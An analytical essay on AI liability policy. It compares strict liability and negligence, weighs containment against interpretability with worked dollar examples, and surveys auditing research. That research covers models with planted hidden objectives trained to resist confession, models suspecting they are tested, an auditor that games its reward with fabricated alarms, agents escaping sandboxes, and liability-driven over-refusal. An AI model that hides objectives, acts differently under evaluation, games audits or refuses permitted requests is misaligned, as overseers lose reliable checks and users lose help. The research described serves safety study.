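Ramakrishnan has the better argument about the extreme case. If a firm released an agent that no sensible person would release, a jury could call that negligent without any theory of activity levels. But most decisions about agents are matters of degree, such as whether to serve 500 customers or 5,000, or whether to release now or test for three more months. A jury could call the larger number or the earlier date negligent only if it had the kind of knowledge that Shavell thinks courts lack. Strict liability probably changes a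 firm's behaviour most in these decisions.

### Benefits the firm does not receive

Society does not necessarily lose when firms deploy fewer or weaker agents. Shavell argues that if a firm gives up an activity because its profits would not cover the harm, the activity was not worth having at that level. Weil (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* and concludes that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits.

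This conclusion holds only if the firm receives all the benefits of its agents as well as paying for all the harm. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI developers don't receive all the benefits. General-purpose models have so many uses that much of their value goes to people who never pay the developer, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm will do too little.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a widely available medicine. A developer can influence how freely its model answers by training it on sample replies and writing principles for its behaviour. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may make the model refuse far more often than is good for the public. Requiring it to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified aligns its interest with the public's.

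Although the user in this example is a customer, a developer that charges a flat monthly subscription receives little of the benefit through the price. A parent who learns the right dose for a feverish child pays the same fee as a subscriber who never asks, so the developer loses little by refusing to answer, while each answer adds to its expected damages. In its published principles for Claude, which Ramakrishnan cites, Anthropic warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

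The same gap appears when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the agent that costs $4 million to contain repairs faults in free software that thousands of other companies use. If containing it would also cost those companies $2 million in lost repairs, the full cost of containment is $6 million. Society would be better off if the firm released the agent, because the expected harm is $5 million. But the firm compares its own $4 million cost with $5 million of expected damages, so it contains the agent, and society loses $1 million.

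More generally, let C be what containment costs the firm, B the benefit that outsiders lose, and pH the expected harm from an uncontained agent. The firm contains the agent when C < pH, but society wants it contained only when C + B < pH. Strict liability therefore leads to too much containment when

C < pH < C + B.

With a $50 million harm, the firm contains an agent that society would be better off having released if the chance that the agent is hazardous is between 8% and 12%. Below 8%, the firm releases it, and above 12%, containment is better for society too. The range widens as the benefit to outsiders grows.

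The benefits that outsiders lose also lead the firm to undervalue understanding. The inspection that catches 70% of hazardous agents and never raises a false alarm is still worth $2.22 million to the firm. It also lets the firm release 93% of the agents it would otherwise contain, which restores an average of $1.86 million in benefits to outsiders. Compared with containing every agent, the inspection is worth $4.08 million to society. If it cost $3 million, the firm would not buy it and would keep containing every agent, although society would gain more than $1 million if the firm bought it. In this case strict liability does favour containment over understanding, because the firm pays for all the harm but not for the benefits that other people lose.

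A negligence rule can avoid this error if the court counts the benefits to outsiders. Containment would then cost more than the harm it prevented, so reasonable care would not require it, and the firm would release the agent. But the firm would also owe nothing for the harm, so it would deploy the agent uncontained for any profit. Doing so is a net benefit to society only if the firm earns more than $3 million from the agent, which is the expected harm minus the benefit to outsiders.

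### Subsidising the benefits instead

Shavell accepts that neither strict liability nor negligence is ideal when an activity benefits outsiders. In his example, each blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, so the price of a job should rise by $4,000. Strict liability raises it by $5,000 and leads to too little blasting, while negligence doesn't raise it at all and leads to too much. Which error is worse depends on the size of the harm and of the benefits. He proposes keeping liability strict and paying the blasting company a $1,000 subsidy per job.

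Weil recommends subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit other people, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. Weil considers it a subsidy, too, when developers can avoid paying for some of the harm their systems cause, but a poorly targeted one, because it gives the most to the firms whose systems do the most damage.

Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not change a developer's motive to block a particular behaviour. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably for an innocent purpose but could be used in an attack. The developer receives the subsidy whether or not it supplies the code, but owes damages only if it does, so refusing still saves it money, however large the subsidy.

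In the worked example, if the government pays the firm $2 million for every agent it deploys, contained or not, the firm still compares $4 million of containment with $5 million of expected damages, and contains the agent. If the government pays the $2 million only for uncontained agents, containing one costs the firm $6 million, including the lost subsidy, so the firm releases it. But the government would then be paying a firm to leave uncontained an agent with a one-in-ten chance of doing $50 million of harm. It would also need a good estimate of what each restriction costs outsiders. Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact such a fine-grained subsidy and doubts that an agency could run it well.

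In theory this is still Shavell's proposal, since he wants the subsidy to equal the outside benefit, which changes with each restriction. The blasting company in his example needs only one subsidy figure because all its jobs are alike. An AI developer makes thousands of decisions about what its model will and won't do, so the disagreement is about what a government can measure.

A jury in a negligence case would have to measure some of the same benefits, but only for the behaviour that led to the lawsuit, whereas a subsidy agency would have to price every behaviour in advance. The developer would still have to guess what a future jury would decide, and Ramakrishnan concedes that mistaken verdicts and legal costs can make firms too cautious under negligence as well. Judges can reduce that caution by dismissing weak claims early.

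A narrower form of strict liability would also affect fewer harmless activities. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) covers only catastrophic harm by developers of the most advanced AI, so answers about medicine doses would normally fall outside it. Other proposals target dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan objects that these are hard to separate from harmless ones, because the skills that let an agent attack a power grid are skills engineers need to find faults in ordinary code. A court would end up weighing risks against benefits, as it does in negligence cases.

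Ramakrishnan is more open to strict liability for clear malfunctions, such as a model that encourages a user to commit suicide. A malfunction that obvious is strong evidence of carelessness, so strict liability and negligence would usually reach the same result. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers looks like a clear malfunction too, but the harm alone would not prove that the firm was careless. In the worked example, when containment costs society $6 million, releasing the agent is the right decision even though one such agent in ten will do harm. Ramakrishnan's preferred rule allows for this case, because it would let a jury infer negligence from the malfunction and let the firm try to rebut that inference.

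### Vaccines and other evidence

Vaccines are the standard example of a useful product that liability drove off the market. They suit the argument because vaccinating a child also protects other people, who pay the manufacturer nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks liability, including strict product liability, has probably forced vaccines off the market or reduced their production. He quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote in 2015 that shielding American manufacturers from liability had revitalised the market, with more research, several new vaccines and partly stabilised prices.

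This is evidence that liability can reduce the supply of a valuable product, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from benefits that manufacturers failed to receive. Besides removing liability, Congress set up a programme in 1986 to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines, funded by a tax on each dose. The price of a vaccine therefore still includes a charge for injuries, much as it would under strict liability. Manufacturers may have returned because the cost had become predictable, not because they had escaped it. The vaccine case also doesn't show what firms do when they can keep a product on sale and restrict only some of its uses, which is the usual choice with an AI agent.

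In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball lists other technologies that developed under limited liability, including rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media. The list can't show that limited liability caused their success, because it leaves out protected industries that stagnated and unprotected ones that did well. Shavell reports that French courts have held people strictly liable for harm done by things under their control since a 1930 case about a delivery truck. Strict liability hasn't eliminated delivery trucks in France, but this example is no better as evidence, because it doesn't show whether the French make fewer deliveries than they would under a negligence rule.

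None of these cases measures over-restriction directly. Doing so would require comparing how often similar models refuse harmless requests, or how long developers delay releases, under different liability rules.

### When understanding lifts a restriction

A strictly liable firm restricts an agent instead of trying to understand it when doing so loses the firm little money. If an agent would earn only $1 million, withholding it costs no more than the cheapest containment in the earlier table, so the firm withholds it and has no use for the 70% inspection.

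The result changes for the agent that would earn $3 million and cost $6 million to contain. Without an inspection, the firm withholds it and earns nothing. With the 70% inspection, the firm releases the 93% of agents that pass and withholds the rest. It then earns an average of $2.79 million and expects to pay $1.5 million in damages, which leaves $1.29 million before paying for the inspection. The inspection is valuable because, without it, strict liability keeps the agent off the market. Under negligence, the firm would already be selling the agent and would not want the inspection.

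Strict liability can thus give a firm a reason to understand its agents, because it makes the firm hold back abilities it would like to sell. Weil includes interpretability research among the measures liable companies would have reason to fund. The incentive should be strongest for abilities that would earn a lot of money and weakest for those that mainly benefit people who don't pay, since the firm loses little by withholding those indefinitely.

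How much interpretability helps also depends on whether the danger comes from the agent or from the person using it. Inspecting a model's internal computations might show whether an agent is likely to break out of a sandbox, but it cannot show whether someone asking about medicine doses intends to take an overdose. To relax a restriction on answering such questions, the developer needs to know more about its users, and checking their identity or watching for signs of distress may help more than interpretability.

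Restricting an agent can also help a firm learn about it or prevent others from doing so. A firm that first releases an agent to a few hundred trusted users can observe its behavior before many outsiders are at risk. But outside researchers need access to a model's internal numbers to study its computations, and Ramakrishnan counts independent interpretability research among the benefits of publishing them. A strictly liable developer has a strong reason to keep those numbers private, because it could owe damages for what strangers do with its model.

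## How much of the return on interpretability a firm keeps

In the worked example, a firm could buy an inspection that catches 70% of hazardous agents. Nobody sells such an inspection yet, so someone must first fund the research. If a firm does, strict liability rewards it only for what it saves on its own agents, even if rivals also save by using the same method. The research may also take years or fail.

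### What auditors can find in late 2026

Researchers test auditing methods by giving a model a secret flaw, training it not to reveal the flaw, and checking whether an auditor can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic study from 2025, four teams investigated a model whose hidden goal was to get high scores from the automated judges used in its training. Three teams found the goal, using interpretability among other methods. All three could search the model's training data, and the interpretability tools helped mainly by leading them to the relevant documents.

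*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned the model and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which gave the model many varied openings of text to continue and did not look inside it, raised this to 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while the best prompting tool reached 86.6%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the interpretability tools made the auditor slightly worse, partly because it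 followed false leads from noisy results.

Some gains were much larger than these averages. One group of models was quietly hostile to AI regulation, and conversation alone exposed this in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, raised that to eight. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, raised it to 14. *Activation Oracles* (2025) had already reported that this tool beat other interpretability methods at extracting secrets from models trained to keep them. But two prompting tools found the hostility in 15 runs.

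A newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model learns to explain the activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activity from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic gave this tool to an auditor investigating a model with a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. With it, the auditor identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

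Other work reports higher scores, but on easier targets. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and dropped six that did not show their planted behaviour often enough when prompted to. A hazardous agent that rarely shows its flaw would resemble the six they dropped.

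### How these rates compare with the 22% threshold

In the worked example, if containment costs $4 million, an inspection has to catch about 22% of hazardous agents to be worth anything. The table shows what an inspection would be worth in that example at some measured detection rates, assuming the rates carried over unchanged and there were no false alarms.

| Test | Detection rate | Value in the example |
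|---|---|---|
| Best prompting tool, all models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 58.0% | $1.67m |
| Interpretability tools, easiest models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 46.9% | $1.16m |
| Conversation alone, easiest models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 40.2% | $0.85m |
| Natural language autoencoders (Anthropic) | 12–15% | Nothing |

The comparison is very loose. The auditors in these tests knew that something was wrong and had to identify it, whereas the inspection in the example has to determine whether an agent is hazardous at all. The planted behaviours were mostly odd or irritating habits, and none was breaking into computers. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted ones are easier to find because the training that creates them changes only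 a small part of the model.

The rates look too low in another respect, because a firm could audit its agent more than once. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, two attempts would find the flaw 28% of the time, which is above the threshold. Attempts on the same model are unlikely to be independent, though, since the second may fail for the same reason as the first.

False alarms matter at least as much. Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would have flagged a harmless one. In the example, a tool that catches 58% of hazardous agents loses all its value if it also flags 46% of safe ones. An auditor that must always list ten suspicions would flag every agent if the firm acted on all of them.

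In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an AI auditor for how concerning its findings looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they rewarded it for identifying planted behaviours, it learned to state conclusions it had not established. They kept false alarms low by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including harmless models in the training. Their auditor questions models without looking inside them, but a firm that paid for interpretability findings would face the same problem.

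The value of interpretability to a firm depends on how much it adds to the tests the firm already runs. On the easiest models in the example, a firm that relied on conversation alone would gain about $0.31 million per agent by moving to interpretability tools, but a firm that already used the best prompting tool would gain nothing by switching. Interpretability could still be worth more for agents that behave perfectly whenever they suspect a test, because questioning would never expose them.

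### Interpretability before a release

Anthropic already uses interpretability to investigate that suspicion. It applied natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one test of whether a model would take destructive actions while writing code, the autoencoders' explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. In conversations with real users, the figure was below 1%.

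By November 2026 this had become a regular measurement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in tests, and a judge scored how far any unspoken belief by the model that it was being tested had shaped its choices. The score was high in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

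A finding that a model suspects it is being tested should lower a firm's confidence in a good test result. But the finding is worth less to the firm without an estimate of how much to lower that confidence, because the firm cannot tell whether the chance of a hazardous agent has risen above the 8% at which containment becomes worth its cost.

### Whether neurons are readable

Inspecting a model would cost less if researchers could interpret its neurons directly. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the text. For years most researchers thought that a typical neuron responded to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

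Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread this evidence. Counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main function in one open language model, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on how much weight weak responses are given. The essay came from the interpretability company Goodfire, as did a later technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Separate work from Anthropic's fellows programme supports the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

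Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, the short piece of text a model processes at one step. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so an auditor would have far more to read even if every neuron were clear. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

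Even if a model's neurons were readable, that would not be enough for a working inspection. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Optimists about interpretability have good evidence that a model's parts are easier to read than most researchers believed, but less evidence that anyone can use those parts to predict what an agent will do.

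### When rivals get the benefit

Suppose it costs $3 million to develop the inspection that catches 70% of hazardous agents, and five firms each plan to deploy one agent like the one in the example. The inspection saves each firm $2.22 million, or $11.1 million in total. If the others can copy the method for free, the firm that develops it loses $0.78 million. So no firm develops it alone, and society misses a net gain of $8.1 million.

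A cheaper method, costing $2 million, might also go undeveloped. Any one firm would gain $0.22 million by developing it, but ten times as much if a rival developed it instead. If all five firms decide simultaneously, without coordinating, and each is equally likely to go ahead, game theory predicts an 88% chance that none will. They might avoid this if they all expected one particular firm to develop the method.

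Larger firms have less of this problem. A firm with two such agents would save $4.44 million, so it would pay for the $3 million method whatever its rivals did. Spillovers therefore do the most damage when research costs more than even the largest firm could save, and when an industry is made up of many small firms.

The developer would find it hard to charge rivals for its findings. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge the value of information before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research fits the standard case for underinvestment, because its results are mostly ideas and algorithms, which spread easily, and much of its cost is fixed and upfront. The paper dates serious work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks only to about 2020, so much of what remains is basic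 research, where spillovers tend to be largest.

However, each user of an interpretability method still bears some of the cost. A natural language autoencoder must be trained on a particular model's internal activity, and it generates hundreds of tokens to explain each piece of that activity. A rival that copies the published recipe still has to pay to apply it. These costs reduce the inventor's disadvantage, but they also make the method less valuable to everyone.

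A developer may not capture the full value of its safety work, even when it has contracts with the customers who benefit. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier's safety training benefits all of them, and each then negotiates a fee to use the model. The supplier may invest too little because the fees return only part of the value the training creates. Tsoy considers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophes.

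Containment research has the same weakness. Suppose a $3 million engineering project would cut the cost of containing each agent from $4 million to $2 million. It would save the five firms $10 million in total but the inventor only $2 million, so again nobody would fund it. Routine containment avoids this problem. When a firm disconnects its own agent from the internet, it bears the loss of usefulness and keeps the whole reduction in damages. Spillovers thus favour existing precautions over new ones. In late 2026 this mostly favours containment, because firms can buy workable sandboxes but not a reliable interpretability test.

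### Returns that arrive late

A sandbox protects outsiders from the day the agent starts work. A research programme may protect nobody for years, and then only from agents that do not exist yet. To compare the two, a firm converts later savings into today's money. A saving of V that arrives in t years has a present value of

V/(1 + r)^t,

where r is the yearly discount rate, the return the firm could earn on its money elsewhere.

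If an inspection will save a firm $2.22 million five years from now, a firm that discounts at 10% a year values that saving at $1.38 million today. At 3%, which is closer to the rates governments use for public projects, the saving is worth $1.91 million. A research programme costing $1.5 million would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the firm. A start-up whose investors demand a 30% annual return would pay no more than $0.60 million.

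Society also prefers to have money sooner, but the firm discounts future money at a higher rate, which creates this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests why AI start-ups may be especially impatient. Many are spending far more than they earn, and an owner who fears losing customers to competitors next year gives little weight to an accident that may never happen.

A method may also be obsolete by the time it is ready, which lowers its value further. If there were a 50% chance that new models would work too differently for the inspection to apply, the inspection's present value at a 3% discount rate would fall to $0.96 million. Society would suffer that loss too, so a firm would be right to turn down the $1.5 million programme for this reason.

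Containment engineering also takes time when it involves new hardware or software, and sandboxes become obsolete as agents grow more skilled. When damages come late, firms have less incentive to take either kind of precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed or hard to trace. But a firm that needs protection this year can buy a sandbox, while it must wait for better inspection. Delay therefore favours containment more clearly than spillovers do.

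### Research that may fail

Earlier in the example, a research programme with a one-in-four chance of producing the 70% inspection was worth $11.1 million to a firm with 20 agents. If the programme cost $8 million, a risk-neutral firm would fund it. But three times in four the firm would lose the $8 million, and a small company might not survive that. Society can spread the risk across firms. If eight firms each pursued an unrelated idea with the same odds, the chance that all of them failed would be only 10%.

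Fear of ruin also affects which precaution a firm chooses once the research is done. A cautious firm may pay more for containment rather than accept a 3% chance of owing $50 million, even when relying on the 70% inspection costs less on average.

Containment can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that the company's own tests had missed. But engineers can recognise a containment failure, so they can attack a sandbox, count the escapes and repair the holes. Interpretability researchers often have no correct answer to compare their results with. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain that they cannot check directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so they made test scenarios more realistic and confirmed that signs of suspicion became rarer. The explanations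 can also get details wrong even when the general theme is right, so researchers look for claims that recur and check them by other means.

Interpretability is a harder investment to manage when a firm cannot tell whether a method works or only seems to. The firm may stop funding a method that works, or trust one that doesn't and release a dangerous agent.

### What liability has done to innovation elsewhere

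Economists have studied how liability affects research in other industries, but none of the best-known work separates research on understanding a danger from research on containing it.

In theory, a strictly liable firm with no spillovers should invest the right amount. Alfred Endres and Regina Bertram modeled this in 2006 with an injurer that can improve its safety technology as well as choose how much care to take. Under strict liability, the injurer keeps everything the better technology saves in care and harm, so it has the right incentive to develop that technology. Under negligence, its incentive depends on how courts change the standard of care when technology improves. A firm gains less from inventing a better test if it expects courts to respond only by demanding more care.

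Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, writing in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2008, identified another problem with negligence. Courts often judge care by industry custom, so a doctor or manufacturer who follows custom is fairly safe, while one who tries something new has to defend it. They concluded that this taxes innovators and subsidises those who copy conventional technology. If sandboxes were customary and interpretability tests were not, an AI firm that replaced some containment with a test would take a legal risk under negligence. Strict liability removes that bias, because custom is no defence.

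The size of the liability also matters. In a 1993 paper, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' product liability costs with their research spending. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research, and at the average level they raised research intensity by about 15%. At very high levels, the effect became negative. This supports the idea that moderate liability encourages firms to invent safer products, while extreme liability makes them give up. However, the study counted all research, including research unrelated to safety.

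Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have since studied medical technology in more detail, starting with American states that limited what patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. Inventors patented fewer medical devices after these reforms, especially in fields where patients sue most often. Doctors who expect lawsuits seem to want safer equipment, so reducing their liability reduced the demand for it.

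Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect for implants. Around 1990, lawsuits over failed jaw and breast implants spread to the large chemical companies that had supplied the materials. For those companies, implants were a tiny market with a huge potential liability, and some stopped supplying it. Compared with patenting of other medical devices, patenting of implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own research on materials showed no significant change. A company that sells AI models to thousands of businesses could likewise restrict access rather than do research, by refusing to serve a small but risky business.

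The radiation study is the most relevant to the choice between precautions. In late 2009, American newspapers and television reported that hospitals had given patients far too much radiation during CT scans. Galasso and Luo found that makers of radiation devices then patented more risk-reducing technology and brought more new products to market than makers of comparable devices. The cause was a change in how buyers saw the danger, so the study provides little direct evidence about liability. It does show that firms can respond to a known danger by making the product safer instead of withdrawing it. Much of this technology limited the dose patients received, which is closer to containment than to understanding.

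The studies give no reason to think that liability always suppresses safety research, but they offer little evidence that it favours understanding. Manufacturers could also build on long-established knowledge of materials and radiation, whereas AI firms have no comparable knowledge of their agents.

### Why firms pay for interpretability anyway

A firm gains more from interpretability than lower damages. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training data with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. Fixing a fault like this improves the product under any liability rule.

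These benefits can make up for the returns a firm loses to spillovers. The firm that was $0.78 million short of covering the cost of a $3 million method would develop it if the method also brought in $0.78 million through a better product, a stronger reputation or easier recruitment.

Firms also publish much of this research voluntarily. Anthropic released the code for its natural language autoencoders and trained versions for several open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organisations worked together to repeat and extend a method for tracing a model's computations. If the companies lost much when rivals used the method, they would have kept it secret. Publication can also help the firm that paid for the research, since outsiders find mistakes and build tools it can use.

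*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition already pushes AI firms to reduce frequent faults that annoy customers, such as invented facts, but gives them little reason to study rare catastrophes. Customers notice when an agent answers in the wrong language, but they may never learn that it was less likely than a rival's agent to attack a stranger's computers. Research that firms fund for commercial reasons may still help with rare catastrophes, because the same tool can reveal both kinds of problem, but it is less likely to produce tests that only the risk of a catastrophe would justify.

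### Grants, prizes and shared research

Raising damages would be a poor way to correct for spillovers. The firm would value the inspection more, but containment would also become more attractive, and useful agents could be driven off the market. Paying for the research directly avoids both problems. In the example, a grant of slightly more than $0.78 million would make it worthwhile for one firm to develop a method worth $11.1 million to the industry. But a government cannot easily tell which firms would have done the work without the money.

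Suppose a $2 million project has a one-in-four chance of producing the 70% inspection. It is worth an average of $2.78 million to the five firms combined, but only $0.56 million to the one that attempts it. A prize of about $5.8 million, paid only on success, would make the attempt worthwhile. The government would spend an average of $1.45 million, the same as it would need to offer as a grant, but under the prize the researcher would bear the risk of failure. A large laboratory could bear that risk more easily than a university group.

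Prizes also need a test that researchers cannot game. Rosu and Wang's auditor learned to produce alarming findings when those earned the reward, and people competing for a prize might do something similar. The organisers could include harmless models and keep the planted flaws secret, but they still would not know whether the winning method worked on flaws that nobody had planted.

The firms could instead share the cost. If each of the five contributed $0.6 million to the $3 million method, each would gain $1.62 million. But any one of them would gain more by staying out and copying the result, so the group would have to restrict the method to members or find a way to make everyone join. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance as one way. If every leading AI firm had to insure through a single body, that body could fund research from the premiums and receive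 most of the benefit in lower claims. The paper still calls public grants essential, because insurers would have little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI that were unrelated to the products they covered.

Interpretability is not always the best use of a public funder's money. In the example, developing the inspection brings the five firms a net gain of $8.1 million, and the project that halves the cost of containment brings $7 million. Doing both brings only $5.8 million, because the inspection saves little once containment is cheap. The inspection would bring less than the containment project if it caught 60% of hazardous agents instead of 70%.

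## Whether the developer or the deployer is made to pay

The firm in the worked example both trains and deploys its agent, so it can choose between inspecting the agent and containing it. So could the AI companies in the 2026 incidents, which were testing their own models. But many businesses that use agents rent a closed model that stays on the developer's servers. Such a deployer can limit the agent's permissions, require a person to approve its actions, or keep it away from risky tasks, but it usually can't examine the model's internal computations. The developer can examine them, and can also restrict what the model does for every customer at once.

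If the law makes only the deployer pay for harm, the deployer will buy containment directly but will get understanding of the agent only if it pays the developer for that.

American law does not yet settle whether the developer or the deployer would pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is among those who want to hold developers financially responsible under existing law, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents show who owes damages when an agent goes wrong. Older cases about dangerous products offer some guidance. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) notes that a bystander injured when a car's brakes fail may recover from the manufacturer. Courts have traditionally refused such claims when the product worked as designed or the owner hurt someone on purpose. An agent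 that breaks into a stranger's computers unprompted resembles the car with failed brakes. If its user ordered the break-in, the case is more like a shooting in which the owner fired a working gun on purpose. It is less clear how a court would treat a user who gave an agent a harmless task and far too much access.

### When the choice makes no difference

Suppose the inspection that catches 70% of hazardous agents now exists, but only the developer can run it, for $1 million per agent. Only the deployer can contain the agent, for $4 million. The cheapest plan is to inspect the agent and contain it only if the inspection raises an alarm. This costs $2.78 million on average: $1 million for the inspection, $0.28 million for containment and $1.5 million in damages.

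If the deployer is liable, it would pay up to $2.22 million for the inspection, and the developer would run it for anything above $1 million, so they can agree on a price in between. They take the same precautions if the developer is liable instead. The developer then runs the inspection, pays the deployer to contain the agents that fail, and raises its price to cover the damages.

This reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily will reach the efficient arrangement no matter where the law first puts the cost. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies it to AI agents and concludes that developers and users should divide the risk by contract, but that courts and legislators must first clarify who is liable.

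Hay and Spier prove that holding only users liable can be enough when a product injures bystanders. Their model assumes a competitive market in which users can see how safe each product is and can pay for any harm they do. Users then handle the product carefully, pay extra for the right safety features, and buy the right amount. Hay and Spier also point out that an employer can supervise and dismiss its staff, while a manufacturer typically cannot control how people use a product after the sale. The developer of a closed AI model is closer to an employer, because it can monitor the model's use and cut off a customer.

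### A model of the AI supply chain

Tsoy's model of October 2026, in which one provider supplies a language model to competing businesses such as travel agencies, reaches a similar result. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each business over an access fee, after which the businesses add safety training of their own and compete for customers. At first only the businesses pay for accidents. The cost of producing one unit, including accidents, is

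a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the provider's safety training and k is the business's own. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general training helps less with a particular business's tasks. β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. Training can reduce the costs in b but not those in a.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable too. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider, safety spending and profits do not change. The access fee rises to cover the accident costs the provider has taken on. This version of the model assumes that the contract fixes the business's own safety training as well as the fee, so neither side can neglect safety after signing.

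New liability, for harms that neither side paid for before, has two opposite effects. It makes each avoidable accident more expensive, which encourages safety training. It also adds costs that no training can remove, so the businesses sell less and gain less from making each sale safer. Let w be the cost of running the model for one unit, and let a_p and b_p be the provider's new unavoidable and avoidable costs. With the highest price any customer would pay set at 1, the incentive to invest changes from being proportional to

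(1 − a − w)b

to being proportional to

(1 − a − a_p − w)(b + b_p).

Suppose that highest price is $100, the costs in a and w come to $40, and b is $1. If new liability adds $0.50 to b and $10 of unavoidable costs, the product of the two terms rises from 60 (60 × 1) to 75 (50 × 1.5), and safety spending tends to rise. If it adds $30 of unavoidable costs instead, the product falls to 45 (30 × 1.5), and safety spending tends to fall. Strict liability is more likely than negligence to lower safety spending in this way, because firms also pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Lower spending per sale doesn't necessarily mean more harm, though, since the same liability reduces the number of sales.

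The model also shows that higher liability may not increase the provider's spending on safety training. While the businesses are still adding safety training of their own, the provider's spending depends on how much of that training it can save them, not on how costly accidents are. Higher accident costs then increase only the businesses' spending.

Tsoy's model includes only one kind of precaution, which both developers and deployers can buy, so it gives no direct evidence of how liability divides money between containment and understanding. If deployers can add only containment, however, the same pattern would lead them to spend the extra money on it. Interpretability would need some other financial justification, because deployers cannot do a cheaper version of it themselves.

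### What keeps the cost from moving

A deployer has reason to pay for an inspection only if it trusts the result. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer simply declared the agent safe instead of inspecting it properly. Relying on the report would then save the deployer only $0.61 million compared with containment, which is less than the inspection costs. The deployer would therefore contain the agent, and the developer would have no customer for its interpretability work.

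The developer could remove this doubt with an indemnity, a promise to pay damages that the deployer would otherwise owe. If it promised to cover any harm done by an agent it had cleared, it would expect to pay $5 million per agent without the inspection and $1.5 million with it. Spending $1 million on the inspection would save the developer $3.5 million in expected damages, and the deployer would not need to know anything about interpretability.

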